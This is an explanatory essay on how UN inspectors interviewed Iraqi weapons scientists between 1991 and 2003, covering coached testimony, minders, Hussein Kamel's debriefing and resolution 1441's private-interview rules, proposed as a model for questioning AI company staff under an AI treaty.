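# Inspectors' interviews of weapons scientists in Iraq as a model for questioning AI researchers

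## Why did UN inspectors in Iraq need to question scientists?

After the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait, the United Nations set out to rid Iraq of its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UN inspectors worked in the country from 1991 to 1998 and again from November 2002 to March 2003. They searched buildings, took samples and copied papers. They also questioned the scientists, engineers and officials who had run the weapons programmes, usually with an Iraqi official in the room. An agreement that barred some kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) might similarly call for outside inspectors to question the staff of AI companies, and the inspections in Iraq left a long record of how such questioning goes.

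### What Iraq had to do

On 3 April 1991, *United Nations Security Council Resolution 687* (1991) offered Iraq a formal ceasefire if it gave up all chemical and biological weapons, all stocks of agent, the research and manufacturing facilities behind them, and every ballistic missile with a range above 150 kilometres. A parallel clause covered nuclear weapons and the material to make them. Iraq had fifteen days to list the locations, amounts and types of all these items. Such a list is called a declaration, a written account that the inspected party (the state or company whose compliance is in question) gives of its own activities and that inspectors then check. The Council would lift its ban on Iraqi exports only once it agreed that Iraq had done all this.

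One condition that turned out to be very important was that Iraq had to accept the destruction of its weapons "under international supervision", so that outsiders could see and count what was destroyed.

The Council assigned the chemical, biological and missile programmes to the new United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), and the nuclear programme to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which already inspected civilian nuclear plants around the world. UNSCOM would help the IAEA and could name extra sites for it to visit. Both were to keep monitoring Iraq after the weapons were gone, in case it restarted the programmes.

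The first round of inspections ran from May 1991 to December 1998 and included several thousand inspections at more than 1,000 facilities, according to *Iraq*, a report for the US Congressional Research Service (Squassoni, 2003). Inspectors destroyed 38,500 munitions and 480,000 litres of chemical agent, and uncovered a nuclear weapons programme that had employed thousands of scientists. Iraqi officials delayed them, bugged their hotels and lied to them about what Iraq could make. By the mid-1990s the Council's members had begun to tire of sanctions and to disagree about how hard to press Iraq. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before US and British air strikes, and none returned for four years.

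The inspectors' account of Iraq's nuclear program was much more complete than their account of its chemical weapons. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) recorded no unresolved nuclear disarmament issues as of December 1998, though the agency still had questions about Iraq's past work on weapon design and on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Squassoni lists about 31,600 chemical munitions, 550 mustard gas bombs and 4,000 tons of precursor chemicals whose fate nobody outside Iraq knew.

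### The return of the inspectors

A year later, the Council's *Resolution 1284 (1999)* replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). UNMOVIC took over UNSCOM's duties and archives, while the IAEA remained responsible for nuclear issues. The Council offered to suspend sanctions if Iraq cooperated in all respects for 120 days. It also required Iraq to give UNMOVIC access to any official or other person under the government's authority it wished to interview, so inspectors had a formal right to question people well before the crisis of 2002.

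UNMOVIC's chronology (2003) records that China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained on the resolution, and that Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, took charge in March 2000. He then spent more than two years training inspectors whom Iraq would not admit. Iraq agreed to readmit inspectors on 16 September 2002. On 8 November the Council adopted resolution 1441, which added a right to interview people in private, and inspections resumed on 27 November. On 7 December Iraq delivered a new declaration of 12,000 pages, which in Squassoni's judgement largely recycled old ones. The second round of inspections lasted sixteen weeks. *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (Blix, 2003) records that the UN flew its international staff out on 18 March 2003, and the invasion began the next day.

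Published counts of inspections in those sixteen weeks differ. Squassoni's figures for the Congressional Research Service are 750 inspections at 550 sites for the two bodies together. *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (Arms Control Today, 2003) gives UNMOVIC's own count as 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of them new to inspectors. The IAEA counted another 237 inspections at about 148 locations. Together, the bodies' counts come to 968 inspections at about 559 sites, with some double counting because the two sometimes inspected together. Squassoni's site figure is close to this combined total, but her inspection figure is close to UNMOVIC's alone and is probably too low, so the bodies' own counts are better. Blix had only about 100 UNMOVIC inspectors in Iraq in February 2003, alongside 15 from the IAEA.

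Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate was the government office that dealt with the inspectors. It wrote to them, supplied lists of names and sent representatives on their trips. A minder is an official of the inspected government who accompanies inspectors or sits in on interviews. Blix told the Security Council that there were sometimes five minders per inspector until Iraq agreed in January 2003 to reduce the ratio to about one to one.

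A private interview, by contrast, has no official, witness or recording from the inspected side. Such interviews were hard to get. In a press statement that month, the IAEA (2003) described a team that flew north to Al Jesira, a former uranium-processing site, to interview one person in private. That person declined to speak privately, and the interview went ahead with a representative of the Directorate present.

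### What Iraq turned out to have

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found the answer that inspectors had been looking for. This US-led team, which had over 1,200 British and American experts, searched occupied Iraq and questioned its scientists, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Report, Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2004), a digest of the group's findings. The group's final report appeared in autumn 2004 under Charles Duelfer, an American who had been a senior UNSCOM official. The group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons by itself in 1991, and it saw no credible sign that Iraq had made chemical munitions since. It found only a small number of old, abandoned shells. Duelfer told US senators that the nuclear programme had also ended in 1991 and that the UN had destroyed the last biological weapons plant in 1996,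 as the broadcaster RFE/RL reported. Saddam Hussein hoped to start again once sanctions ended, and Iraq kept some production capacity that it thought could pass as civilian. But he had no formal written plan for a revival and no staff or infrastructure in place for one, according to the Los Angeles Times' account, *Iraq's Illicit Weapons Gone Since Early '90s, CIA Says* (2004). Duelfer believed that no hidden stocks remained, but he could not prove it or rule out that some material had left the country before the war. Still, the best available evidence indicates that Iraq's denials in 2002 and 2003 were correct on the main point.

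### Why people counted as evidence

Even if Iraq had nothing left to find, it could not easily prove this, in large part because it could not account for everything it had once held. To check a declaration, inspectors started with the quantity of an agent or munition that Iraq had made or imported, then subtracted what Iraq had used in its war with Iran in the 1980s and what they had seen destroyed themselves. Iraq had to explain whatever was left over. It said it had destroyed the rest on its own in 1991, which broke the rule that destruction be supervised and meant that no outsider had counted anything. Iraq also claimed, as Arms Control Today notes, that it had no documents to support this account. The gaps were large, and one Iraqi document suggested to UNMOVIC that some 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for.

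Blix found the lack of records hard to believe. He told the Council that Iraq had a highly developed administration, and that if it could now name the people who had carried out the destruction, it surely also had records of the quantities. This was a reasonable inference, but Duelfer's later experience is some evidence against it. According to PBS's report of his testimony (2004), he complained that the regime had been careful to avoid keeping written records. His complaint was about the regime's habits in general, however, and does not show what Iraqi officials wrote down in the summer of 1991.

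Excavation could supply some of the missing evidence. Iraq said it had destroyed 157 R-400 bombs built to carry biological agents, and early in 2003 it began to excavate the site. Arms Control Today reports that this work accounted for 104 bombs. UNSCOM had earlier dug up 24 there, bringing the total to 128, and the liquid in two of the newly found bombs tested positive for anthrax. These finds were decent evidence for Iraq's account, but they could not show how many bombs Iraq had built or how much anthrax it had produced to fill them.

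Destruction was harder to verify for liquids, such as the anthrax and the ingredients of the nerve agent VX that Iraq said it had poured into the ground twelve years before. Iraq proposed to measure them, but Blix reported that his experts were "not very hopeful". He concluded that inspectors still needed documents and the testimony of the staff who had handled the material. On 12 February 2003 the National Monitoring Directorate sent him the names of 83 people who had taken part in the chemical destruction. In his last briefing to the Security Council, Blix said that before his inspectors had to leave, they had interviewed only a handful of the many participants in the chemical and biological destruction (*Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, 2003).

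Inspectors needed to talk to people partly because records were missing and partly because much of Iraq's equipment had civilian uses, so finding it proved little. When inspectors followed up intelligence about germ factories on trucks, they found mobile food-testing laboratories and containers of seed-processing equipment. The IAEA also investigated Iraq's attempts to buy large quantities of high-strength aluminium tubes, which might have been meant for centrifuges or, as Iraq maintained, for rockets. The engineers who order such tubes know their purpose, which can't be determined by measuring them. But interviews are not the only way to find out. The IAEA relied on field investigation and document analysis, and found no evidence that the tubes were meant for anything but rockets.

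Skilled people are also part of a weapons programme, and a state that wants to rebuild one needs them more than it needs any particular building. Iraq gave the IAEA an updated list of 430 key technical staff from its old nuclear programme, with their current workplaces. From that list and interviews with centrifuge experts, the IAEA worked out that less than a third of the old centrifuge group still worked at the company that had succeeded it. This is evidence that a programme is not running, which is the hardest kind to find and would be difficult to get from searching sites alone.

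Inspectors questioned people because documents were missing and the physical evidence was ambiguous, but this did not make testimony good evidence. Squassoni calls the inspectors' task logically impossible because it meant proving a negative. Blix conceded that years without a significant weapons find were equally consistent with Iraq having destroyed the items or hidden them effectively. A frightened chemist might say "we poured it away" in either case. Blix held that the burden of proof lay with Iraq, but that nobody was entitled to conclude that something existed merely because it was unaccounted for. He also thought that the regime, itself under suspicion, cast a shadow over every interview.

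### The same problem with AI

An agreement on AI might let developers build tools, which perform a bounded task on request, but ban training autonomous agents, which pursue goals over many steps with little human direction. It would also ban covert projects, meaning prohibited work hidden from the verifier (the international body or state that checks compliance). A verifier could count chips, meter their use and read training code, but the same chips can train either kind of system, often with much the same code. A tool may need only some further training to become an agent, or a program that calls it in a loop and lets it act on the results. Chip counts can also miss undeclared chips, and a code review covers only the code that the company hands over. An insider, a person who knows of a violation whether or not they took part in it, might be able to tell the verifier what a training run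 was for, or that a second data centre exists. A company that claimed to have deleted a forbidden model would be in roughly the same position as Iraq when it claimed to have destroyed its banned weapons, but deleted files leave no physical remains, such as bomb casings, for inspectors to dig up.

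## What did the interviews of 1991 to 1998 reveal?

UNSCOM and the IAEA spent seven years questioning insiders whose government had largely decided what they should say. The inspectors learned a good deal from these interviews, but they usually got the main facts first from suppliers, documents or the equipment itself. Iraqi officials then confirmed about as much as the inspectors could already prove. Iraq made its largest admissions in August 1995, after the general who had run its weapons programmes fled to Jordan.

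### How the inspectors questioned people

In a report issued after the inspections ended, UNSCOM listed interviews of Iraqi staff among its five main forms of work, along with checking declarations and inspecting sites (United Nations, 1999). Much of the questioning took place in what the inspectors called technical talks, in which a visiting team of specialists went through a declaration or a programme with Iraqi counterparts, whose answers were in effect the government's. In other interviews, inspectors asked individuals about their own work. The two kinds of interview overlapped. In April 1994, according to the chronology CBW Events, a seven-member chemical team interviewed senior Iraqi officials to verify information, and people of that rank presumably spoke for the state whatever the format.

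Inspectors could ask for a person by name, but Iraq had a lot of say over who turned up. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of filmed conversations from a US government laboratory, veterans of the IAEA's work in Iraq recall that the government at first sent "spokespersons" whom it had briefed but who did not really know the subject. Officials sat in to make sure that nobody departed from the party line. Sometimes they apologised that the person did not want to talk. One veteran, Jacques, eventually met a man who had refused in this way. The man berated him for the whole meeting, which convinced Jacques that the refusal had been genuine. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that in June 1997 the Security Council still had to demand that Iraq give inspectors access to officials for interviews.

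Jacques conducted dozens of interviews and made it a rule never to tell anyone that they were lying, because he thought the person across the table was on duty and deserved respect. He tried to separate the answers he could rely on from those the person had been ordered to give. His colleague Rich remembers a decent man, assigned to speak about centrifuges, who began to sweat whenever he started on the official line. The inspectors teased him and told him to put his notes away. They could see that he was reciting, but they still did not know the true answer.

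Language also caused problems. Many Iraqi scientists spoke good English, but others needed an interpreter, and few interpreters knew both Iraqi Arabic and a technical field such as microbiology or missile guidance. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a later review of both rounds of inspections, says inspectors tended to treat testimony like evidence in a court, dissecting badly phrased answers and holding them against the speaker or his colleagues. The review describes this as hazardous because a mistranslation could become accepted as fact. A second translation of a document often differed from the first, sometimes markedly, and spoken answers are harder to check than documents.

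### The nuclear programme

The nuclear inspectors' first big success, in the summer of 1991, came from a car chase rather than an interview. In late June, the Washington Institute recounts, Iraq kept an IAEA team from inspecting places where the team suspected there were banned items. Inspectors saw trucks driving off and chased them until armed men got out and started shooting. The trucks carried parts of calutrons, machines that use large magnets to separate out the form of uranium a bomb needs. Iraq had denied having such a programme but declared one in July. The physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar had run it, and its main plant was at Tarmiya. So when inspectors came to question Jafar and his staff, they already knew the programme existed and needed the scientists mainly to explain how it worked and how far it had got.

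For about four years, Iraq went on denying that it had tried to design a weapon. The IAEA concluded from other evidence that a site called Al Atheer was the weapon laboratory and destroyed it in 1992, but Iraq did not acknowledge the site's purpose until 1995.

Coached answers did more damage in the case of the centrifuges. During their third inspection, the nuclear inspectors had a single design for the Iraqi machine, which came from a stolen German one. Even the team's centrifuge experts, who were some of the best in the world, could not make the details fit together. Rich recalls that Iraq took two years to produce the man who understood the design, and that this man cleared up the confusion in five minutes. Most of the other questions about centrifuges stayed open until August 1995. Rich judged that about four years of work would have taken four months if inspectors had met the right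 people at the start, and Jacques agreed. Both men were recalling events long afterwards, and inspectors have an obvious reason to stress the value of access. The delay also harmed Iraq, which was under sanctions the whole time.

Iraqi officials admitted to the centrifuge work but kept saying it was done at Tuwaitha, the country's well-known nuclear research centre, when the real centre was at Rashdiyah. This still puzzled Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA in August 1995, when he met General Hussein Kamel, the former head of Iraq's military industries. UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) records their meeting. Zifferero pointed out that the Iraqis had described the project in full detail but still insisted on the wrong site. Kamel replied that the strategy was to hide the sites. The coached answers held up partly because most of the information given with them was true.

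According to Jacques, interviews became far more useful after August 1995, when inspectors could speak to anyone who had worked on a given report. Iraqi managers, like managers elsewhere, had written that everything was under control. The engineers' accounts let the IAEA correct the managers' overstated reports and distinguish real failures from those that were part of the concealment.

Jacques describes an unlikely answer that turned out to be true. Two Iraqi teams that should have worked together claimed that they had not. The inspectors did not believe them and repeated the question at meeting after meeting. Finally, they put both teams at the same table, where the teams so obviously hated each other that Jacques accepted the claim. No document would have settled the question as well, but this approach took a long time and required inspectors to be able to choose who was in the room.

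### The growth medium

Growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria, was the key evidence in UNSCOM's investigation of the biological programme. Iraq had an offensive programme, with a production group under the microbiologist Rihab Taha, but until mid-1995 it maintained that it had only ever had a small defensive research project, in which ten people had written ten papers.

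According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), UNSCOM reviewed all its information from inspections, technical talks and friendly governments in the autumn of 1994 to try to account for the equipment and growth medium that Iraq had acquired. Iraq's former suppliers also provided information, which UNMOVIC later described as crucial for judging Iraq's declarations. The review strengthened a suspicion that Al Hakam, a remote plant that Iraq described as an animal-feed factory, made biological weapons agents. Inspectors then returned to Iraq and interviewed more than 50 people.

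UNSCOM reported to the Security Council in April 1995 that an Iraqi government import agency had bought nearly 39 tonnes of bacterial growth medium in 1988, supposedly for hospital laboratories. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate the purchase would have lasted about 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five. Hospitals also usually need packages of a kilogram or less, because medium spoils quickly once opened, and this medium had come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. UNSCOM found about 22 tonnes still in storage, but the other 17 tonnes was missing.

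Iraq said the quantity and packaging were a one-off mistake. It claimed that the missing 17 tonnes had gone to provincial hospitals in 1989, and that rioters destroyed them after the Gulf War, along with all the paperwork. UNSCOM noted that none of it had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad, and that nobody had resupplied the looted hospitals, although tonnes of the same medium were in storage. Meanwhile, the Ministry of Health had kept buying its usual small quantities, including a few kilograms of two media only months after the import agency had bought more than two tonnes of the same ones. Iraq produced delivery documents, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

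Iraq also contradicted itself about equipment. When UNSCOM showed that Iraq had bought four machines for filling containers, Iraq acknowledged them and said that bombing had destroyed them at Salman Pak. But it had earlier declared that it moved all the equipment out of Salman Pak before the bombing and lost none there. Iraq also denied trying to order particularly virulent strains of anthrax, though the potential supplier had confirmed the order to UNSCOM. USINFO (2002), a US government news service, reported that Richard Spertzel, who led UNSCOM's biological inspections, remembered many falsified documents and interviews full of inconsistencies.

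The interviews probably added little to the purchase records as evidence that the programme existed. UNSCOM's review came before the round of 50 interviews, and a 195-year supply of medium is strong evidence on its own. But a purchase record leaves open the possibility of an innocent mistake, and inspectors had to ask for Iraq's explanation to learn that it was weak. The explanation also gave them more to check. They could not have looked into which hospitals had lost medium to rioters without first being told about the riots. However, UNSCOM reported most of these stories as Iraq's claims, without separating what individuals said in interviews from what the government wrote in its declarations, so it is hard to measure how much the interviews contributed.

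### From denial to admission

Iraq's admission that it had run an offensive biological programme was a political decision. United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) contains UNSCOM's account of the summer of 1995. In late May, Iraq refused even to let its people meet the biological experts who had come with UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus. Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz offered a trade. If UNSCOM said that the chemical and missile files were closed and the IAEA said the same of the nuclear file, Iraq would address the biological question in late June. Ekéus's next report was favourable enough for Aziz's purposes. On 1 July, in a short oral presentation, Iraq acknowledged the programme and said it had produced biological agents in quantity, but denied having put any of them into weapons. The evidence about growth medium had made Iraq's earlier denial very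 hard to keep up, and Iraq seems to have chosen the date in the hope of getting sanctions lifted.

The new account was also false. An UNSCOM team went through a draft with Iraqi staff in July and noticed that Iraq had consistently left out whatever might point to filled weapons or to the military. The team also strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its figures for production and for medium used to account for the missing tonnes. A serious drawback of showing an inspected party what you know is that it can then build its next story to fit. The team advised Iraq not to submit the draft, but Iraq submitted much the same account on 4 August, still denying any biological weapons.

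Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, left Baghdad three days later. He had run all the banned programmes for long periods. By 13 August Iraq had invited Ekéus back, and on 17 August it withdrew the declaration it had just made. It now said it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents shortly before the Gulf War. Of the bombs, 100 held botulinum toxin, 50 anthrax and 16 aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer. Iraq put its total production at 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin, 8,500 litres of anthrax and 2,200 litres of aflatoxin.

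No inspector had spoken to Kamel at that point. Ekéus met him five days after the admission, so Iraq confessed because of what he might say. The government claimed that Kamel had ordered technical staff to hide the information and keep it from Aziz. The IAEA received the same account with its own invitation to Baghdad, and in *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions 687, 707 and 715* (1995) it wrote only that Iraq had "purportedly" withheld material on Kamel's instructions. Al-Saadi, then an adviser to the Iraqi presidency, was still blaming Kamel in *The Concealment Theory and Priority Issues* (1998). Kamel had told inspectors that Al-Saadi was directly involved in the biological programme. The government's account is hard to reconcile with what UNSCOM's side told Aziz in August 1998, according to the transcript *Aziz-Butler 3 August Talks*. They told him that he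 himself had said the biological denials were made on his personal instructions.

After the admissions, Ekéus complained publicly on 20 August that Iraq had not handed over any documents. Shortly afterwards an Iraqi general suggested that Ekéus stop on his way to the airfield at a farm that the general said belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, the inspectors found boxes with more than half a million pages, mostly about the nuclear programme, along with microfiches, videotapes and computer disks. Iraq had always said that it destroyed all such papers in 1991. Officials now recalled an order from the summer of that year to pack up the important documents and hand them to the security services, which gave no receipts.

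The effect on interviews is clearest for the nerve agent VX. In March 1995 Iraq had declared a laboratory project that ran from April 1987 to September 1988 and failed. With the new papers in hand, UNSCOM's chemical team confronted its Iraqi counterparts in September, and they acknowledged a much larger programme. UNSCOM concluded that the programme had begun by May 1985, continued until December 1990 and produced VX on an industrial scale. Iraq had previously declared making 10 tonnes of choline, an ingredient of VX. It now admitted making 65 tonnes, enough for about 90 tonnes of VX. When Iraq revised its declaration, it changed only the parts the team had cited as examples of what was wrong. UNSCOM told the Council that with missiles, too, Iraq had for most of the period supplied new data only when the inspectors clearly had the information from elsewhere.

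A later review of the VX investigation (United Nations, 2005) credits interviews with helping to identify gaps in Iraq's declarations. Purchase data had revealed the ingredients, defectors supplied information about weapons, and laboratory samples contained traces of decayed VX. The biological case seems similar. Interviews helped inspectors find inconsistencies in Iraq's account, and other evidence usually showed them what had happened.

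After August 1995 Iraqi staff described biological studies that appeared in none of the documents, so the interviews now provided new information as well as a way to test lies. But they were still a poor way to establish what Iraq had destroyed. Iraq said the order to destroy the biological weapons was oral, and nobody could give an exact date for the order or the destruction. Iraqi officials showed UNSCOM a site where they said they had blown up the warheads, then changed their story and could not say with certainty where the destruction had taken place. This looked like evasion, but it could also have been honest confusion about a hurried job four years earlier. In September 1997 Iraq submitted another biological declaration, which an international panel of experts unanimously found incomplete and technically flawed.

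### Hussein Kamel in Amman

Ekéus met Kamel in Amman for about three hours on the evening of 22 August 1995, with Zifferero and Nikita Smidovich of UNSCOM. Kamel had left Iraq with his family and no Iraqi official was present, so the meeting came closer than almost anything else in those years to the private interviews abroad that resolution 1441 later provided for. It was not wholly private, because the interpreter came from the King of Jordan's court. The record consists of Smidovich's notes of the interpreted conversation, though journalists later called it a transcript.

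Kamel told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons. According to Smidovich's notes, he said, "I ordered destruction of all chemical weapons," and added that no biological weapons or missiles remained. But he said Iraq had kept the means to start again: missile blueprints, moulds for making parts, nuclear information on computer disks, and two launchers for Russian missiles, which the Special Guards were hiding in the same place as the disks. When Smidovich asked why anyone would keep launchers without missiles, Kamel called it the first step back to production. He also told the inspectors not to underestimate themselves, because they were very effective in Iraq. UNMOVIC's reviewers later cited his interview as evidence that inspections had deterred Iraq from restarting its programmes.

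The interviewers made some mistakes. Ekéus began the biological part by explaining UNSCOM's own diagram of the programme, and many of his questions contained their answers. When Kamel said that there had been very few biological warheads, Ekéus offered the number 25, and Kamel said yes. Iraq had given UNSCOM that number five days before, and Kamel's agreement did almost nothing to confirm it. If he had given a figure unprompted, it would have been a real check.

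He was also wrong, or at least unreliable, on several points, and not fully candid even though he was abroad and an enemy of the regime. He said first that Iraq had destroyed the biological weapons after inspectors arrived, then before they arrived, then in the month they arrived. He said that the VX programme had ended with the Iran-Iraq war in 1988, but UNSCOM concluded from documents that it ran until the end of 1990. He said that there had been no flight tests of chemical warheads, or possibly one, but within weeks Iraq admitted to three. When Zifferero told him that the Iraqi government had described a crash programme, begun after August 1990, to make a bomb from reactor fuel, Kamel denied it. The government had no obvious reason to invent such a programme at that moment, so he was probably mistaken, or protecting himself because he had overseen so much of the work.

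He told the inspectors that Saddam Hussein was not hiding weapons. There is decent evidence that this was true, because he also said he would now work against the regime, and a defector with that aim had every reason to claim the opposite. But he said he had ordered the weapons destroyed himself, and he may have wanted the credit.

Ekéus did not believe Kamel. He told the BBC years later that Iraq had never proved that it destroyed many of its biological and some of its chemical weapons, and that growth medium was still missing. Missing growth medium had helped inspectors expose a false denial a few months earlier, in the spring of 1995. Ekéus also had a recent reason to distrust claims of destruction. Iraq had declared in 1992 that it destroyed 89 missiles on its own, but UNSCOM had since established that the number was 83. Iraq had inflated the figure to hide missile tests and its own production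 of engines. Ekéus's doubts were therefore reasonable, but the Iraq Survey Group's findings in 2004 suggest that Kamel was right about the weapons.

The public heard only part of what Kamel had said. *Star Witness on Iraq Said Weapons Were Destroyed*, by the media-criticism group FAIR, notes that for years he was best known for his role in exposing Iraq's lies about its biological weapons. President George W. Bush cited him in a televised speech on 7 October 2002, the week Congress was due to vote on authorising war. Democracy Now!'s *Top Iraqi Defector Says Iraq Destroyed* contrasts that speech with the debriefing, which the Newsweek reporter John Barry had obtained. Newsweek published Barry's article in its issue dated 3 March 2003, seven and a half years after the meeting in Amman and less than three weeks before the invasion.

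Kamel's debriefing was never secret. Ekéus confirmed the meeting to journalists in Amman the next day, according to Reuters' *United Nations (U.N.) official in charge of eliminating Iraq's weapons* (1995). Major Izz al-Din al-Majid, a cousin of Saddam Hussein who had defected with Kamel, joined the debriefing at about ten in the evening and told the inspectors about two missile moulds that had been hidden on his farm until 1992. Kamel went back to Iraq in 1996 and died violently soon after. According to Asia Times' *Selective reading and choice friends* (2003), the major did not go back with him. He stayed in Jordan and later moved to an undisclosed place in Europe.

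## What did resolution 1441 allow, and how did the private interviews go?

Hussein Kamel could talk to inspectors without an Iraqi official in the room only because he had fled to Jordan. In November 2002, Security Council resolution 1441 gave inspectors the right to arrange private interviews themselves, in Iraq or abroad. They never held one abroad. In Baghdad, UNMOVIC requested 54 private interviews between January and March 2003 and got 14. Those who refused usually wanted an Iraqi witness present or, from February on, wanted the interview taped.

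### The interview clauses

The 1999 resolution that created UNMOVIC had already given inspectors a general right to question people. Paragraph 5 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441* (2002) made that right much more specific. Iraq had to provide "immediate, unimpeded, unrestricted, and private access" to every official or other person UNMOVIC or the IAEA wanted to interview, and the inspectors would choose the manner and place. They could interview people outside Iraq and help them and their family members travel. They alone would decide whether an Iraqi observer could attend.

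Paragraph 7 gave inspectors the right to the names of everyone who worked, or had worked, in Iraq's chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes and their supporting facilities. Paragraph 10 asked all UN member states to recommend whom to interview and under what conditions, so foreign intelligence services could pass on names.

Iraq had already seen some of these terms in a letter of 8 October 2002, in which Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told Al-Saadi what they believed they had agreed with him in Vienna. The letter said that inspectors could interview anyone in Iraq with relevant information and would choose how and where. Iraq had not confirmed these terms by the time the Council voted, so the Council attached the letter to the resolution and made it binding. The letter did not mention interviews abroad, and it left the National Monitoring Directorate responsible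 for escorts who would help inspectors communicate with the people they wanted to interview.

An early US and British draft, published online by CASI, a Cambridge-based campaign against the sanctions, already had the clause on interviews abroad and on families, but it was stricter about observers. It required interviews to take place without anyone from the Iraqi government ("shall"), while the final text let the inspectors decide ("may"). The draft also let only the Council's five permanent members recommend interviewees.

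The change from "shall" to "may" helped inspectors, because they could accept an observer when the alternative was no interview at all. The IAEA did this several times. But it also meant that a scientist who met inspectors alone had chosen to do without an observer, instead of just following a rule that forbade one, and his government might ask him why.

The resolution also put all of its duties on the Iraqi state. Iraq had to give access to people, but nothing obliged any individual to answer a question. Paragraph 8 forbade Iraq to threaten or harm the staff of the UN, the IAEA or member states, but did not mention interviewees or their relatives. If Iraq failed to cooperate fully, it would be in further "material breach" of its obligations. The Council would then have to discuss the breach, and in the winter of 2002 everyone understood that this might lead to war. However, it was hard to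 say whether a scientist's refusal to be interviewed counted as Iraq failing to cooperate. Iraq could permit every interview and still have none take place if all the scientists chose to refuse.

### The lists of names

Blix asked Iraq for the personnel list in a letter of 12 December 2002, and by the end of the month he had one with over 500 names, according to an IAEA press statement. He was not impressed by it, and in his 27 January briefing to the Council, summarised in the United Nations' *Security Council Briefed by Chief UN Weapons Experts on First 60 Days* (2003), he put it at about 400 names for the chemical, biological and missile programmes. (The higher figure included nuclear staff, which probably explains the difference.) UNSCOM had interviewed more than 3,500 people from those programmes, or knew of them from documents and other sources. Iraq added about 80 names after talks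 in Baghdad in January, bringing its list to around 14 per cent of UNSCOM's number.

UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) mentions a more damaging problem with the December list, which left out people Iraq itself had named in earlier declarations. UNMOVIC could tell only because it had UNSCOM's archives. Without them, inspectors would have had little way of knowing whether 400 names covered a tenth of the workforce or nearly all of it.

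The interviews were held up mainly because inspectors had no way to connect people to particular events, above all to the destruction of 1991. They already had many names, since Britain had given them a database of about 6,000, though it had limited information on who had done weapons work after 1991. Only in February 2003 did Iraq begin to provide lists of people who had taken part in the destruction. Arms Control Today gives a final count of 31 lists, five of which named experts who had handled or destroyed banned materials.

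### Why nobody went abroad

The military news site StrategyPage wrote in *Intelligence* (2002) that the Council had included the clause on interviews abroad "at American insistence". The reasoning was that scientists would talk honestly only if the Iraqi government could not punish them or their families, and it could punish anyone in Iraq. The interviews of the 1990s offered some support for this. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, inspectors sometimes had to question people in groups of 25, with minders present, and reported that several senior scientists were lying.

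Blix accepted a good part of this argument. He told a press conference on 15 November 2002 that most of the earlier interviews had gone rather well, but that in quite a number of them Iraqi representatives had clearly intimidated the person being interviewed. He said that he understood the need for interviews abroad and that defectors had been a very important source. His worry was how to get people out of the country if their government would not let them leave. (The record of this is in the Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*, part of the British official investigation into the war.)

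American officials wanted him to start at once. In December the Secretary of State, Colin Powell, said that inspectors should give high priority to interviews outside Iraq and that Iraq was obliged to make the witnesses available (Dawn). The Senate had passed the Iraq Scientists Immigration Act, which offered a fast track to American citizenship for Iraqi scientists willing to expose the alleged weapons (Democracy Now!, 2002). According to Steve Nadis's *Spiriting away scientists*, in The Scientist, the administration also asked UNMOVIC to seek defections aggressively, and some officials wanted to remove weapons experts by force if they would not leave voluntarily.

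Blix replied that his team would not abduct anybody and was not "serving as a defection agency". He welcomed suggestions from governments but said the choice was UNMOVIC's. He told the Security Council that scientists would have to consent before anyone took them abroad. ElBaradei was a little more open to the idea. Without committing to anything specific, he said in Vienna on 13 December that the IAEA would not hesitate to use its new authority "if there is a need", Dawn reported.

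Powell was right that Iraq had to make witnesses available, but a government that can produce a witness on demand can also tell him what to say. Forced removal would have been worse, and even ethics aside, it is hard to see what it could have achieved. If foreigners had taken a chemist from his home, he would have had no particular reason to confide in them, and he could later have said that he told them anything he did under duress.

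Consenting was dangerous because the scientist had to agree while he was still in Iraq, and then leave with his family in full view of a government that might consider this treason. Even an invitation could cause trouble. An Iraqi scientist named Hamza, whose house inspectors had searched, told journalists that one of them had suggested he leave the country by pretending to take his wife abroad for diabetes treatment. He said that he had declined, and he called the offer "mafia behaviour", according to Dawn. This is only his account. Whether or not the inspector made the offer, a scientist who thought others might suspect him of considering one had good reason to denounce it in public.

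The resolution does not define "family members". StrategyPage pointed out that an Iraqi's family included parents, aunts, uncles and cousins, and that the government might punish any of them for what one relative did. Before Christmas, Blix stressed that it would be impractical to take extended families out of Iraq, though the government could use them as leverage if they stayed behind, the South African Mail & Guardian reported. Cypriot officials expected to house scientists and their families in the Larnaca hotel where the inspectors had their field headquarters. If each of the 38 people whom UNMOVIC had asked for private interviews by early March had brought twenty relatives, the party would have numbered about 800.

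Nobody had settled where the scientists would live afterwards, either. The resolution contained no guidelines on how to get them out, where to interview them or how to handle requests for asylum, as TIME reported in January in *UN Moves to Take Iraqi Scientists Abroad*. Cyprus agreed to host the interviews but refused to grant asylum. Britain and the United States had offered to take people in, and by early March Blix said that several countries had offered asylum, according to Fox News' *Blix: Iraq Shows Signs of Compliance*. But a scientist deciding in January whether to put his cousins at risk would have wanted a firmer commitment than an offer.

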